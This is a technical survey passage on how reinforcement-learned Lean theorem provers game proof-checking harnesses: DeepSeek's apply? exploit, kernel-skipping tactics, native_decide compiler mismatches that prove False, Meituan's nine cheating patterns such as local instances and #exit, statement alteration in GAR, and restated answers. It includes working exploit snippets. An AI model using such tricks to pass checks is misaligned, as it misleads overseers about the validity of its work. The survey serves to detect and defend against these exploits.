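The 13 extra problems are weaker evidence than they appear. The small model made about 674,000 attempts, 1,024 on each of 658 problems, and the harness keeps any attempt that passes and discards the rest. If all 13 successes were exploits, the model need only have written the winning combination about once in 50,000 attempts, which could happen by accident.

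Later evidence makes an accident less likely. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, ran the released 7B model on PutnamBench and audited the axioms of every proof that compiled. They removed 4 proofs at 32 attempts per problem, and 8 at 128 attempts, because the proofs depended on `sorryAx` even though they didn't contain the word `sorry`. Four in about 21,000 attempts is roughly ten times the rate in the calculation above. They also tested provers from two other developers but report the problem only for DeepSeek's. They used Lean 4.15.0, so it makes sense that the placeholder showed up in an axiom check instead of vanishing with the theorem.

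The counts rose to 11 and 19 when Vamshi and Yang used a tree search that directs further attempts towards plans whose proofs have compiled. Such a search could favor exploits as training does, but they decline to attribute the increase to it.

Rute wondered why the model hadn't used `apply?` far more often, since it could have closed almost any goal. Only one of the 439 published miniF2F solutions relied on the exploit. However, the exploit needs two ingredients, and miniF2F is a poor place to look for it because DeepSeek's models could already solve most of those problems legitimately. GasStationManager inferred from the revised score table that the one miniF2F case came from the large model. If so, the large model had found the bug at least once but did not use it regularly.

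The cause may also be broader than reinforcement learning. Ren and colleagues describe the GRPO stage as an improvement to the reasoning mode, but the exploit appeared in the direct mode, which was trained by expert iteration. In each round, DeepSeek sought proofs only for problems it had not yet solved, so an exploit could have been the only accepted proof of its problem. The small model was also trained on attempts that DeepSeek had collected while training the large one. All of these routes select proofs by whether the harness accepts them, so the model very probably learned the exploit in training, but the public record doesn't show at which stage. Counts of the combination at successive checkpoints would show when it was learned.

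### Programs that add theorems without the kernel

In the DeepSeek case, Lean never added the theorem. A Lean file can also add a false theorem to the environment without the kernel checking it, because the programs the file runs can read and change the environment. The commands `#eval` and `run_cmd` run such a program directly, and `elab` attaches one to a new tactic or piece of syntax.

Normally a program adds a theorem through a function called `addDecl`, which calls the kernel. Another function, `addDeclWithoutChecking`, doesn't. An option for debugging, `debug.skipKernelTC`, makes the ordinary route skip the kernel as well:

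```lean
import Lean
open Lean Elab Tactic

elab "cheat" : tactic => do
  let goal ← getMainGoal
  goal.assign (mkConst ``True.intro)

set_option debug.skipKernelTC true in
theorem two_eq_five : 2 = 5 := by
  cheat
```

The new tactic `cheat` fills any goal with `True.intro`, the proof of the trivial proposition `True`. The kernel, not the elaborator, checks that a tactic's term fits the goal. With the option off, the kernel would reject `True.intro` as a proof of `2 = 5`, and Lean would report an error. With it on, Lean adds the theorem to the environment. The file contains no placeholder or new axiom, so Lean gives no warning. `#print axioms` correctly reports that `two_eq_five` depends on no axioms, so an axiom whitelist would accept it.

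Searching the submission for the option's name would stop only this version. A program in the file could assemble the name from pieces and then set the option, or it could call the unchecked function instead. In Jiang's thread, Leni Aniva proposed an option with the same weakness, which would forbid new axioms for the rest of a file. Mario Carneiro replied that this would work until the model learned to switch it off.

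Unlike the `apply?` exploit, this one comes from people who know how Lean works, and nobody in the thread had seen a prover use it. Zhu thought a model was very unlikely to run operating-system commands from a Lean file, because its training data contained no examples. Alex Meiburg disagreed, arguing that language models have been trained on plenty of Lean code that interacts with the operating system. He thought a model might begin using such code for an innocent calculation, then use it to interfere with a test. Lean's developers don't claim to protect against such code. The release notes for version 4.33.0 in the Lean Language Reference describe running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel as "already known to be unsafe".

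### Replaying the finished environment

The remedy is to check the results again outside the session that read the file. When Lean compiles a file, it saves the resulting declarations to disk. A replay program starts a new process, loads the imported libraries, and passes each saved declaration to the kernel. It does not run the file's tactics or commands, so the options and syntax they set up have no effect. The kernel rejects `two_eq_five` because the type of `True.intro` does not match the theorem's statement.

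Rute (2025) pointed out in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* that the replay tool lean4checker would not by itself have caught DeepSeek's exploit, because Lean had abandoned the theorem and left it out of the saved file, so the kernel had nothing to reject. To catch such cases, the harness must also look for the target theorem by name among the replayed declarations and compare its statement with the official one. SafeVerify does this, and for the faulty miniF2F solution it reported that the theorem was "not found in submission".

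Replay still needs the axiom whitelist, because the kernel accepts `sorryAx` and declared axioms the second time as well. The original file must also be unable to reach the replay program or the official statement, because its code has already run during compilation with whatever machine access the harness allowed. A second pass through the same kernel also repeats any fault in the kernel's rules.

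## Proofs by native_decide, which trust the compiler

The tactic `native_decide` runs a calculation in compiled code and gives the kernel only the answer, as an axiom. Replaying a file exposes theorems that never reached the kernel, but it cannot settle whether a proof by `native_decide` is sound. Mathematicians and trained provers use the tactic for finite calculations that would take the kernel too long. People have also used it to prove `False` in several ways.

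### One calculation, checked two ways

A proposition is decidable in Lean if there is a procedure that works out whether it is true and returns a proof of it or of its negation. Claims about a limited range of whole numbers are usually decidable, since the procedure can try every case. Both theorems below state that the square of a number under 10 never leaves remainder 2 on division by 4:

```lean
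theorem squares_a : ∀ n : Nat, n < 10 → n * n % 4 ≠ 2 := by
  decide

theorem squares_b : ∀ n : Nat, n < 10 → n * n % 4 ≠ 2 := by
  native_decide
```

For each theorem, Lean builds a procedure that checks the remainders for n = 0 to 9. The first tactic, `decide`, produces a proof term that relies on the procedure returning `true`. The kernel checks this by evaluating the procedure under the rules of the logic, unfolding one definition after another. According to the Lean Language Reference, the elaborator evaluates the procedure once before this, and the variant `decide +kernel` skips that first evaluation. If the procedure returns `false`, the tactic fails.

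With `native_decide`, Lean compiles the procedure, runs it and checks that the result is `true`. It then adds an axiom that in effect reads:

```lean
axiom squares_b._native.native_decide.ax_1_1 :
  decide (∀ n : Nat, n < 10 → n * n % 4 ≠ 2) = true
```

The kernel completes the proof from this axiom without trying any of the ten cases.

Up to Lean 4.28.0, every such calculation relied on a single general axiom, `Lean.ofReduceBool`. It states that a true-or-false expression has whatever value the compiled code gives it, and the kernel ran that code itself. In *Heads up*, Breitner (2026) announced the change to one axiom per calculation. Lean's developers have deprecated the old axiom but not yet removed it. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026), a number theory paper with a Lean proof, still relies on it and describes it as deprecated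 in version 4.34.1.

The new axioms are easier to trace, because a user can click on one and jump to the tactic that added it. A single theorem can depend on many of them, as the main theorem in *Exact rational certificates and a Lean formalization of the eleven-variable Vasc inequality* (2026) does on 1,215. A harness that permits `native_decide` therefore can't list the allowed axioms in advance. It could permit every name of the form above, but a policy that controls the file could then declare its own false axiom under such a name.

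### What the proof now depends on

*The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) uses `native_decide` for a large search and lists what its proof relies on besides the kernel: Lean's compiler and runtime, the C compiler that built its checking programs, and the arithmetic library those programs use. *count-catcher* (2026), a tool that turns the output of counting programs into Lean theorems, names two more dependencies. Lean replaces some library definitions with faster functions without proof that they are equivalent, and it loads a precompiled program without testing that it matches the definition the kernel sees.

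That last dependency can fail without anyone writing faulty code. In *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23*, the researchers changed the definition of a toy checker but kept the library compiled from the earlier version. Lean ran the old code, recorded its answer as an axiom about the new definition, and accepted a proof of `False`.

The substituted functions exist because the definitions easiest to reason about are often slow to run. In Lean's logic, an array is a wrapper around a list, and a natural number is zero or the successor of another natural number. Compiled programs use contiguous memory and ordinary binary arithmetic instead. Programmers make such substitutions with three attributes. Two require no proof: `implemented_by`, which makes the compiler use a different Lean function, and `extern`, which makes it use code from outside Lean. The third, `csimp`, replaces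 a function with one that someone has proved equal to it.

The compiler's substitutions don't affect an ordinary proof about arrays, because the kernel works from the definitions alone. With `native_decide`, every substitution that the calculation uses has to be correct. Any file can add more substitutions, so Carneiro (2025), in *ofReduceBool and all that*, described the tactic as trusting "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler".

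### A mismatch that proves False

Mac Malone posted a short demonstration in a forum thread that Yoshida (2023), in *Array.anyM is inconsistent*, had started. This is a lightly edited version:

```lean
def one := 1

@[implemented_by one]
def zero := 0

theorem oops : False := by
  have h₁ : zero ≠ one := by decide
  have h₂ : zero = one := by native_decide
  exact h₁ h₂
```

The definition of `zero` is 0, but the attribute makes compiled code run `one` in its place. In the line for `h₁`, the kernel unfolds both definitions, compares 0 with 1 and finds them different. In the line for `h₂`, the compiled program compares 1 with 1 and returns `true`, and Lean records this result as an axiom that `zero` equals `one`. The last line combines `h₁` and `h₂` into a proof of `False`.

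A policy needs control of the whole file to do this, since the attribute has to come before the theorem. A harness that supplies the statement and lets the policy write only what follows `by` would prevent this. But Lean's library already contains some mismatches, which a policy can use without defining anything.

### Mismatches in Lean's own library

Yoshida's thread began with one of these. The expression `#[true].any id 0 2` checks whether an array contains a true entry between positions 0 and 2. The array has only one entry, so the range runs past its end. The definition gives true, but the compiled version handled the out-of-range limit differently and returned false. Someone had reported the fault about ten months earlier, and Martin Dvořák had meanwhile used it to write a joke proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Scott Morrison fixed it two days after Yoshida's post, explaining that nobody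 had had the time before.

A second mismatch involved a counter that Lean keeps of the work it has done. Lean's logic treats a program that interacts with the outside world as a function of the world's state. The library defined that state as a type with only one value, so logically two readings of the counter must be equal. When the compiled code runs, the counter increases between readings, so `native_decide` can prove that they differ. Robin Arnez posted this contradiction in *Using `native_decide` to prove False?*, a thread started by Rute (2025). Rute pointed out that the whole argument fits inside one tactic proof, so restricting the policy to the proof body would not prevent it.

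It was also hard to tell whether the fault had been fixed. In July 2025, Rute found that the example no longer worked and thought Lean had been patched. Arnez replied that the compiler had only become better at simplifying the code, and adding an unused parameter brought the contradiction back. Cameron Zwarich, who was writing a fix, wanted to repair all the known `native_decide` bugs, starting with those that reinforcement learning on Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, was likely to hit. Rute thought it was most likely to hit bad `implemented_by` substitutions, which he said were fixed as soon as anyone found them. The array bug was an exception and went unfixed for ten months.

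An axiom whitelist rejects all of these proofs because of the extra axiom, but it would not have stopped an exploit that Carneiro described in *soundness bug* (2023). He defined a value that is true if a random byte is at least 128, then used `Lean.reduceBool`, the function behind the old axiom, to make the kernel run the compiled code twice. Each run has an even chance of returning true or false, so a quarter of the time the first returns false and the second returns true, which is what the proof needs. The result was a proof of `False` for which `#print axioms` listed no axioms. The proof doesn't contain the word `native_decide` either, and Rute cited it as a reason not to rely on banning tactics by name. Zwarich said in 2025 that his fix would make `sorryAx` appear in the axiom list for Carneiro's example.

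Release notes in the Lean Language Reference also describe a smaller bug, now fixed, in Lean's axiom listing. The list for a `native_decide` proof could omit `Lean.trustCompiler` because Lean didn't follow references from one axiom to another. An axiom whitelist would still have rejected the proof for using `Lean.ofReduceBool`.

### The string slice and Fermat's Last Theorem

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published another short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, with a screenshot of Lean 4.33.1 showing blue check marks beside it. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* traces the "proof" to `String.Pos.Raw.extract`, a low-level function that cuts a piece out of a string. If a program asks for one byte at an extremely large position past the end of the text, the function's definition returns the empty string, but the compiled version returned the entire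 original string.

The proof applies this function to the text "a truly marvelous proof" and proceeds as in Malone's example:

1. Ordinary evaluation, following the definition, proves that the slice is empty.
2. `native_decide` runs the compiled version and adds an axiom stating that the slice is the whole text.
3. Together these make the empty string equal to a non-empty one, which is a contradiction.
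4. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the contradiction.

Lean reported no error because every step was valid, given the false axiom that the compiled code had supplied. For the finished theorem, `#print axioms` lists the three ordinary axioms and `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`, so anyone who read the list could see that the proof depended on the extra axiom. Trail of Bits therefore say the fault is not a kernel soundness issue. A harness that looked only for errors and `sorry` warnings would have rewarded the proof, while one with an axiom whitelist would have rejected it.

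The company found the fault while using the language model GPT-5.6 to test a new method of code review. A Lean developer proposed a fix for the memory-safety part about 90 minutes after the report, and another corrected the remaining difference in meaning five days later. The company says the fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, so a prover could have used it in any training run that used one of those versions and allowed `native_decide`. The company doesn't mention a trained prover doing so.

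### Should a trainer allow it?

The main argument for allowing the tactic is speed. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* puts compiled evaluation at between 100 and 1,000 times the speed of the kernel. In *Formal Foundations and Proof-Carrying Certificates for q-ary Covering Codes in Lean 4* (2026), the same proofs can run as compiled code or in the kernel, where the largest files can need hours and hundreds of gigabytes of memory. That is too much for a harness that checks dozens of attempts at each of thousands of statements. Banning the tactic would make some correct proofs fail, and training would then push the policy away from them.

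Sometimes `decide` fails for reasons unrelated to the mathematics. *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026), an analysis of a trading card game, uses `native_decide` in 145 of its 2,627 theorems because the kernel evaluates a looping function badly. The paper describes full kernel checking as demanding but feasible.

The kernel can handle very large calculations if researchers put in enough work. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) confirms that no three consecutive numbers below 10^14 are all powerful. A number is powerful if it is divisible by the square of each of its prime factors. The paper forbids `native_decide`. The researchers proved the general steps once, divided the range into 3,204 pieces, and had the kernel evaluate a true-or-false check for each piece. Few policies are likely to find such a plan while an easier tactic earns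 the same reward.

Another objection is that the tactic rewards brute force. The claim about squares has a short proof that works for every n, because an even square leaves remainder 0 and an odd square leaves 1. If the statement covers only a limited range, trying every case is also a valid proof when the calculation is right, and it earns the same reward. But the policy then learns nothing that would help with an unlimited range. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list `native_decide` shortcuts among their evaluation loopholes and recommend that harnesses disallow the tactic or restrict it carefully. They also warn that plain `decide` can make a task trivial if the statement is too concrete, so banning `native_decide` limits brute force without removing it.

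The more serious objection is that so many functions must be correct. How much this matters depends on the training problems. A policy working on olympiad algebra is unlikely to slice a string at an enormous position, and Patrick Massot doubted in Yoshida's thread that mathematicians would encounter arrays at all. Statements about programs use strings and arrays constantly, so a policy trained on them could accidentally find a function whose compiled answer differs from its ordinary one. To prove unrelated theorems, it would also have to combine the two answers, as the Fermat proofs do. It is less likely to do that by accident, but the resulting lines would work on every statement in the training set.

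Lean users disagree about whether `native_decide` could become trustworthy. Voss (2025), in *Trusting native_decide*, guessed that verifying the compiler might take tens of millions of dollars of labor. Carneiro suggested in that thread that it could be enough to ban or whitelist `implemented_by` and `extern`, and to track the axioms behind `csimp` proofs. Lean would have to do this while compiling, because the saved file doesn't record how the compiler reached its result. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* applies a version of this idea to its own code. Its script confirms that none of the project's definitions used by its 25 checkers is marked `implemented_by` or `extern`. This rules out Malone's trick, but readers must still trust the compiler and the standard library.

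### Who uses it, and what a ban costs

Mathlib does not accept `native_decide`, but its automatic checks still did not enforce this rule in May 2025, when *Linter for native_decide* (Rothgang, 2025) proposed a check for it. Comparator also rejects the tactic. The instructions for h1, a prover described in *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), let the model use `native_decide` to gather evidence while exploring, but SafeVerify rejects any final proof that depends on it. The model can thus find out with little effort whether a claim is true before looking for a proof that the kernel can check.

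Kimina-Prover, Harmonic's prover Aristotle and Anthropic's general model Claude Opus 4.5 have also produced finished proofs with `native_decide`, according to *Automated verification of native_decide* (GasStationManager, 2025). In the same thread, Kim Morrison urged people to keep asking the owners of such systems to turn the tactic off by default. A harness can also allow the tactic by accident. Vamshi and Yang describe Kimina Lean Server, software for checking proofs in reinforcement learning, as returning a success status, error messages and whether the proof used `sorry`. Both a legitimate `native_decide` proof and the Fermat proof pass all three checks.

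The 11 Kimina-Prover solutions that SafeVerify flagged roughly indicate how often a trained prover relies on `native_decide`. GasStationManager did not give the total number of solutions, but miniF2F has 488 problems, so with at most one solution per problem the share is at least 2%. DeepSeek's published solutions to the same benchmark seem not to use the tactic, since SafeVerify rejected only the `apply?` proof.

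If none of those 11 problems had another proof, Kimina-Prover would lose 11 solutions under a ban on `native_decide`. The actual loss would probably be smaller. GasStationManager later built an AI agent that replaces `native_decide` with ordinary proofs, and it eventually succeeded on every case tried. The cases came from Aristotle's solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and a few of Kimina-Prover's solutions. Henrik Böving, a Lean developer, objected that this won't work for calculations whose certificates run to hundreds of megabytes. GasStationManager agreed, but said that AI proofs tend to use the tactic for small base cases. A prover trained without `native_decide` from the start might learn other methods and lose even fewer solutions, but nobody seems to have published scores for the same prover trained with and without it.

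The successful replacements are also the best evidence about whether these provers were exploiting the compiler. An ordinary proof of the same claim shows that the compiled calculation gave the right answer. OpenAI's model o3 examined one Kimina-Prover solution and found that it used the tactic to count the members of a small set. In these cases the provers relied on the compiler, but there is no documented case of a trained policy using a mismatch between compiled and kernel evaluation to prove something false. The evidence covers only a few finished solutions, though, and a mismatch could have earned rewards during training without appearing in them. Trainers could look for mismatches by logging every `native_decide` calculation and re-evaluating the smaller ones with `decide +kernel`, where a false result would directly identify one.

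## Changing the statement or its surroundings

A policy can earn a false reward with a sound proof if it changes the theorem's meaning. The kernel checks the theorem against the definitions in the environment and has no record of the problem that the trainers set. An axiom whitelist and a replay don't catch this either, because the proof is sound.

The best-documented case comes from the training of LongCat-Flash-Prover, a model with 560 billion parameters that the Chinese company Meituan released in March 2026.

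### The surge at step 80

Meituan's harness checked only that a file compiled and that its target theorem was unchanged, so the prover could edit everything else. The prover had to be able to add helper lemmas before the main theorem, because its longer proofs rely on them. But it could also change the imports, add definitions and give symbols new meanings.

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* reports that the share of accepted attempts rose sharply around the 80th training step. The team found this suspicious and traced it to the editable part of the file.

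The prover's use of the Lean compiler may have sped up the exploit's spread. Like Leanabell-Prover-V2, it can call the compiler during an attempt. In one printed example, it stops as soon as the compiler reports a pass and treats the task as complete. An exploit that compiles would end an attempt the same way.

### Nine patterns of cheating

The team demonstrates all nine kinds of cheating on problem B3 from the 2025 Putnam competition. In that problem, S is a nonempty set of positive integers, and whenever n is in S, so is every positive divisor of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ. The question is whether S must contain every positive integer, and the answer is yes.

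| What the pattern defeats | Pattern | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| The match between theorem and problem | Rewritten theorem | The theorem keeps its name but says only that `True` is equivalent to `True` |
| | `#exit` before the theorem | Lean stops reading before it reaches the theorem |
| The limit on assumptions | Declared axioms | An axiom of `False` proves the theorem |
| | Added variables | A contradictory premise becomes a hypothesis of the theorem |
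| Lean's own checks | Macros and other new syntax | New syntax bypasses normal elaboration or hides errors |
| | Unsafe definitions | The theorem and a helper each cite the other as proof |
| The meaning of the statement | Redefined concepts | A power function always returns 0 |
| | Local instances | Every number divides every other |
| | Altered prerequisites | A constant that should be 2025 becomes 15 |

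Meituan's original harness should have caught a rewritten theorem, since it compared the target with the original. Placing the command `#exit` before the correct theorem gets around a text comparison, because the theorem is in the file but Lean never processes it and reports no errors in it. Lean would also ignore a `#print axioms` command that the harness appended to the file, but a harness that treats a missing axiom list as a failure would still reject the file.

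Added variables are subtler. Lean lets users declare a hypothesis once and share it among the theorems that follow:

```lean
variable (h : False)
include h

theorem two_eq_five : 2 = 5 := h.elim
```

The statement on the theorem's line is 2 = 5, but Lean adds to the environment the theorem that `False` implies 2 = 5, which is true and needs no axiom.

Lean normally requires a recursive definition to terminate, because otherwise a proof could rely on itself. The keyword `unsafe` lifts this requirement for code that people want to run but not reason about. Meituan's demonstration exploits this by declaring the target as an `unsafe def` instead of a `theorem`, so a harness has to compare the keyword as well as the proposition.

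Problem B3 doesn't use a custom power function or a named constant, so the demonstrations of redefined concepts and altered prerequisites use hypothetical versions that do. Both tricks make the difference of the two powers 0. Every number divides 0, so every positive integer is in S.

### Making every number divide every other

The local instance works on the problem exactly as written. In Lean, the divisibility symbol `∣` has no fixed meaning. Lean looks up what it means for the type in question, in a registered entry called an instance. The library's instance for natural numbers makes `d ∣ m` true when m is a multiple of d. If a file registers another, Lean uses the more recent one. The policy therefore needs only one line above the theorem:

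```lean
local instance : Dvd ℕ := ⟨fun _ _ => True⟩

example : (7 : ℕ) ∣ 10 := trivial
```

The new relation returns `True` for any two numbers, so Lean now accepts `trivial` as a proof that 7 divides 10. The word `local` restricts the change to this part of the file.

An honest proof of B3 takes some number theory. First rewrite the difference:

$$2025^n - 15^n = 15^n\,(135^n - 1)$$

S has at least one element, and 1 divides everything, so 1 is in S. Now suppose that S contains every positive integer below m, where m is at least 2. Write m = ab, where a has no prime factors other than 3 and 5, and b is divisible by neither.

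1. If b is greater than 1, let n = a·φ(b), where φ(b) counts the integers from 1 to b that share no factor with b. Since φ(b) is less than b, n is less than m and therefore in S.
2. The power 15ⁿ contains enough 3s and 5s for a to divide it. By Euler's theorem, b divides 135ⁿ − 1. Hence m divides the whole product, and m is in S.
3. If b is 1, then n = m − 1 works, because only the 3s and 5s matter.

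With the false instance, the proof needs no number theory. For any positive integer d and any element n of S, the claim `d ∣ 2025 ^ n - 15 ^ n` now means `True`, so the hypothesis puts d in S.

The theorem's text is identical in both files. `#print axioms` would list no axioms beyond the usual three, and a replay would succeed, because the conclusion does follow under the new meaning of `∣`. A checker can detect the change only by comparing the two statements after elaboration or by inspecting what else the file contains.

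### The test on 1,024 problems

Meituan chose to check the rest of the file. The team wrote a small parser that turns Lean text into an abstract syntax tree, a structured list of the file's declarations and their parts. It compares the candidate's tree with the original problem's and looks for forbidden components. The parser works outside Lean, so it can't follow new syntax that a file defines, which is one good reason to forbid such syntax.

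The team then resumed training from the step 80 checkpoint with the repaired reward, discarding the steps in which the exploits had spread. The later model had already learned to favor them. The pass rate did not surge again.

To compare the two runs, the team had both models write proofs for 1,024 training problems and applied the checks one after another.

| Proofs that pass | Exploiting model, step 100 | Repaired model, step 96 |
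|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 1,003 | 715 |
| And the target comparison | 999 | 702 |
| And the syntax-tree check | 286 | 499 |

By step 100, the old harness would have rewarded the exploiting model on almost 98% of the problems. Only 286 of its 999 accepted proofs passed the new check. The target comparison had removed only four proofs, as expected, since the model had trained against it.

The repaired model wrote 213 more valid proofs than the exploiting one after nearly the same amount of training. This suggests that the exploiting model cheated on some problems it could probably have proved, as well as on ones it couldn't. The team had also selected training problems on which earlier attempts sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, which makes this more likely.

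The repaired model's figures also have a gap, since the syntax-tree check rejected 203 of its 702 proofs (29%). Some of these may be exploits left over from before the restart. A surge around step 80 means the policy was already using the tricks at least occasionally by then, and 16 more steps might not have removed them all.

Alternatively, the checker may have rejected valid proofs. A mathematician might reasonably add a local instance, a shorthand notation or a shared variable to a file, and a strict comparison could reject a proof for any of these. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* does not report how often this happened, so the 499 and 286 are best read as counts of proofs that passed the checker. The number of valid proofs may be higher.

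If the checker was wrong about all 203 proofs, it rejects 29% of honest work. If it rejected the exploiting model's honest proofs at the same rate, that model wrote roughly 402 honest proofs, and the other 597 of its 999 accepted proofs were still exploits. The rate might be higher for that model, though, because its training gave it no reason to avoid harmless constructions that the checker forbids. Reading a sample of the rejected proofs, or running the checker on proofs from well before the surge, could settle the question.

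The syntax-tree check doesn't stop a model from using false helper lemmas. Meituan's harness accepts sketches whose lemmas are still unproved, so it would also accept a sketch built on a false lemma. In its tree-search prompt, the team tells the model never to introduce a false lemma to derive a contradiction, and to declare the target unprovable instead. The prover can't complete a proof that depends on a false lemma, but the sketch could still earn a reward if the harness scored it by itself.

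### A penalty for altered theorems

Meituan's policy mostly left the target theorem unchanged because the harness compared it with the original. In *GAR*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) measured what a prover does when it isn't penalized for rewriting the theorem. They further trained Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, an existing open prover, on problems that a second model composed during training. The prover wrote 16 proofs of each statement.

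Before this training began, the prover altered the statement in at least one of the 16 proofs for 43% of the theorems. Over the next four steps the figure rose to 48%, 60%, 72% and 74%. The researchers attribute this to the prover's long reasoning, in which it learns to notice and correct its own mistakes. A prover can also "correct" a difficult statement into a simpler one and prove that instead. It can develop this habit from a useful skill, without knowing Lean's weak points.

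A theorem counts towards these percentages even if only one proof in 16 changed it. The percentages imply that at least about 3.4% of proofs changed the theorem at the start of this round of training and 8.1% at the end. The true rates are probably higher, since the prover is likely to change some statements more often than others. The prover was already changing statements before this round, and training made it do so more often.

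With a penalty in place, the share of theorems affected stayed below 40%. An accepted proof earns

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,m,$$

where m is 1 if the proof altered the statement and 0 if it did not. (The printed formula omits failed proofs, which presumably earn 0.) The model that composes problems also loses reward when its problems lead the prover to alter them. Wang and colleagues chose a penalty over a ban because they expected a ban to suppress the prover's ability to correct itself. Their experiment compares the penalty with no penalty at all, so it doesn't test that expectation.

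GRPO weakens such a penalty because it rescales the rewards within each group. Suppose 15 of the 16 attempts in a group fail and the other succeeds by altering the statement. That attempt gets a reward of 0.5 instead of 1, but its advantage is √15, or about 3.9, the same as an honest proof would have received. The penalty has an effect only if the group also contains an honest proof. With one honest proof, one altered statement and 14 failures, the honest proof gets an advantage of about 3.4 and the attempt that altered the statement gets about 1.5, so training still makes the alteration more likely, but less strongly.

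The choice of training problems makes this worse. The researchers excluded statements with a pass rate above one half. If altered proofs count as passes, the average reward in any remaining group that contains one is below 0.5, so the altered proof always has a positive advantage. The penalty on the problem composer may therefore account for much of the two penalties' combined effect, but the comparison run removed both together and can't separate them.

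The researchers counted every proof with an altered statement as wrong in the final benchmark scores, so their improvement on miniF2F from 77.9% to 80.3% doesn't come from altered theorems. A harness could apply the same rule in training by inserting the official statement itself and taking only the proof from the policy. This would also prevent the local-instance trick, because the instance has to come before the statement. The drawback is that the policy would have to state its helper results inside the proof instead of as separate lemmas.

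### Problems that leave the answer blank

Some statements have a part that the solver must fill in. Problem 2 of the 1962 International Mathematical Olympiad is to find all real numbers x that satisfy √(3 − x) − √(x + 1) > 1/2. A formal version can include the answer, so that the solver only has to prove it, or leave a slot for the answer. *Discover and Prove* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) calls these Easy Mode and Hard Mode. By its count, 340 of the 660 problems in PutnamBench and 45 of the 100 in CombiBench have a Hard Mode version.

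Here is a small example of a Hard Mode problem:

```lean
abbrev answer : Set ℕ := sorry

theorem problem : {n : ℕ | n ^ 2 < 10} = answer := by
  sorry
```

The solver replaces the first `sorry` with an answer and the second with a proof. The expected answer is {0, 1, 2, 3}. But the solver can also give the question back:

```lean
abbrev answer : Set ℕ := {n : ℕ | n ^ 2 < 10}

theorem problem : {n : ℕ | n ^ 2 < 10} = answer := rfl
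```

The term `rfl` proves by reflexivity that something equals itself. The theorem's text is unchanged and the proof adds no axioms. A tool that compares the file with the official one must allow differences in the slot, because the task is to fill it.

The trick also works for yes-or-no questions. In Meituan's version of B3, the statement to prove is that `True` is equivalent to the claim about S, where `True` represents the answer "yes". If the policy had to supply the answer in place of `True`, it could supply the claim itself and prove that the claim is equivalent to itself. B3 as printed prevents this because the answer is already filled in, and Meituan's nine patterns do not include the trick.

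Banning reflexivity would not be enough. Putnam problem A1 from 1990 defines a sequence by its first three terms and a rule for computing each later term. Solvers must find a formula for it as the sum of two well-known sequences, and the expected answer is n! + 2ⁿ. PutnamBench accepts any two integer sequences as the answer, because "well-known" has no formal counterpart. A policy could enter the original recursive definition as one sequence and zero as the other, then prove the result by a short induction without finding a formula.

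The simplest guard is to fill in the official answer beforehand. PutnamBench offers versions with and without the answer, so a trainer can use the ones that include it. This removes the exploit but gives the solver a hint that human contestants don't get. The hint may matter less than it seems, because Liu and colleagues report that leading language models find the right answer to more than 80% of the problems, while formal provers prove fewer than 10% of them. A prover in training therefore mostly needs to learn how to prove the answer.

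A fixed answer can weaken the statement in another way. In miniF2F's version of the 1962 problem, the theorem states only that every solution x lies in a certain range, so a prover doesn't have to show that every number in the range is a solution. The Hard Mode version avoids this by treating the answer as a set that must equal the set of solutions. A trainer can have both protections by stating the theorem as an equality of sets and writing in the official set.

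Liu and colleagues' system separates choosing the answer from proving the statement. A general language model solves the problem in ordinary language, checks its own reasoning and writes the answer into the Lean statement. A prover then receives the statement with no slot left to fill. The prover can't change the answer, and its success doesn't train the model that chose the answer. The general model could still fill the slot with a restatement of the question, so someone should check the answers as well.

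A benchmark that lets the prover fill in the answer has to compare that answer with the official one. Lean can check a proof that the two are equal, but the proof must use only weak methods, such as simplifying arithmetic. Proving that a restatement of the question equals the official answer amounts to solving the problem, so if stronger methods were allowed, a restatement could pass whenever those methods could solve the problem. If the methods are too weak, the benchmark would reject correct answers written in an unusual form.

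For now, this exploit mainly concerns benchmarks. As far as Liu and colleagues know, all automatic translation methods produce Easy Mode statements, so the large machine-made collections that trainers use contain no slots.

### Faults in proof servers

Even when the statement and answer are right, the harness can misinterpret Lean's output. The DeepSeek proofs that Vamshi and Yang removed in their August 2026 axiom audit had all passed version 2.0.0 of Kimina Lean Server, which Meituan used as the basis for its own software. When a removed proof contained a construction known from DeepSeek's exploit, the researchers also deleted that construction and confirmed that the rest of the proof no longer compiled.

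The audit covered four benchmarks, but all the removed proofs came from PutnamBench. The table compares DeepSeek's PutnamBench results with those of Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, which did not change after the audit.

| PutnamBench problems solved | DeepSeek, before audit | DeepSeek, after audit | Goedel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts, 32 per problem | 13 | 9 | 18 |
| Independent attempts, 128 per problem | 18 | 10 | 22 |
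| Tree search, 32 per problem | 27 | 16 | 26 |
| Tree search, 128 per problem | 44 | 25 | 36 |

The audit removed between 31% and 44% of DeepSeek's apparent solutions and changed which prover came out ahead. With tree search, DeepSeek's model had appeared to beat Goedel's 27 to 26 and 44 to 36, but after the audit it trailed 16 to 26 and 25 to 36. Anyone relying on the server's results to choose a model for further training, or for generating training data, could have picked the wrong one.

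The exploit did not carry over to the two physics benchmarks. On one of them, DeepSeek's model tried the same constructions on only 1 of 200 problems, and none of those attempts compiled. Vamshi and Yang suggest that the model doesn't know the physics library well enough to set up the surrounding code. If so, a harness that looks sound on one kind of problem may fail on another.

As the researchers state, the audit covers only axioms, so it would have passed a file with the false divisibility instance. It also flagged a proof only if `sorryAx` appeared in the output, so it would have missed a file in which `#exit` prevented the query from running.

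Matching theorems by name can also fail. A harness that looks up a theorem only by name will accept Meituan's rewritten theorem, and one that searches the text for the name will accept a theorem placed after `#exit`.

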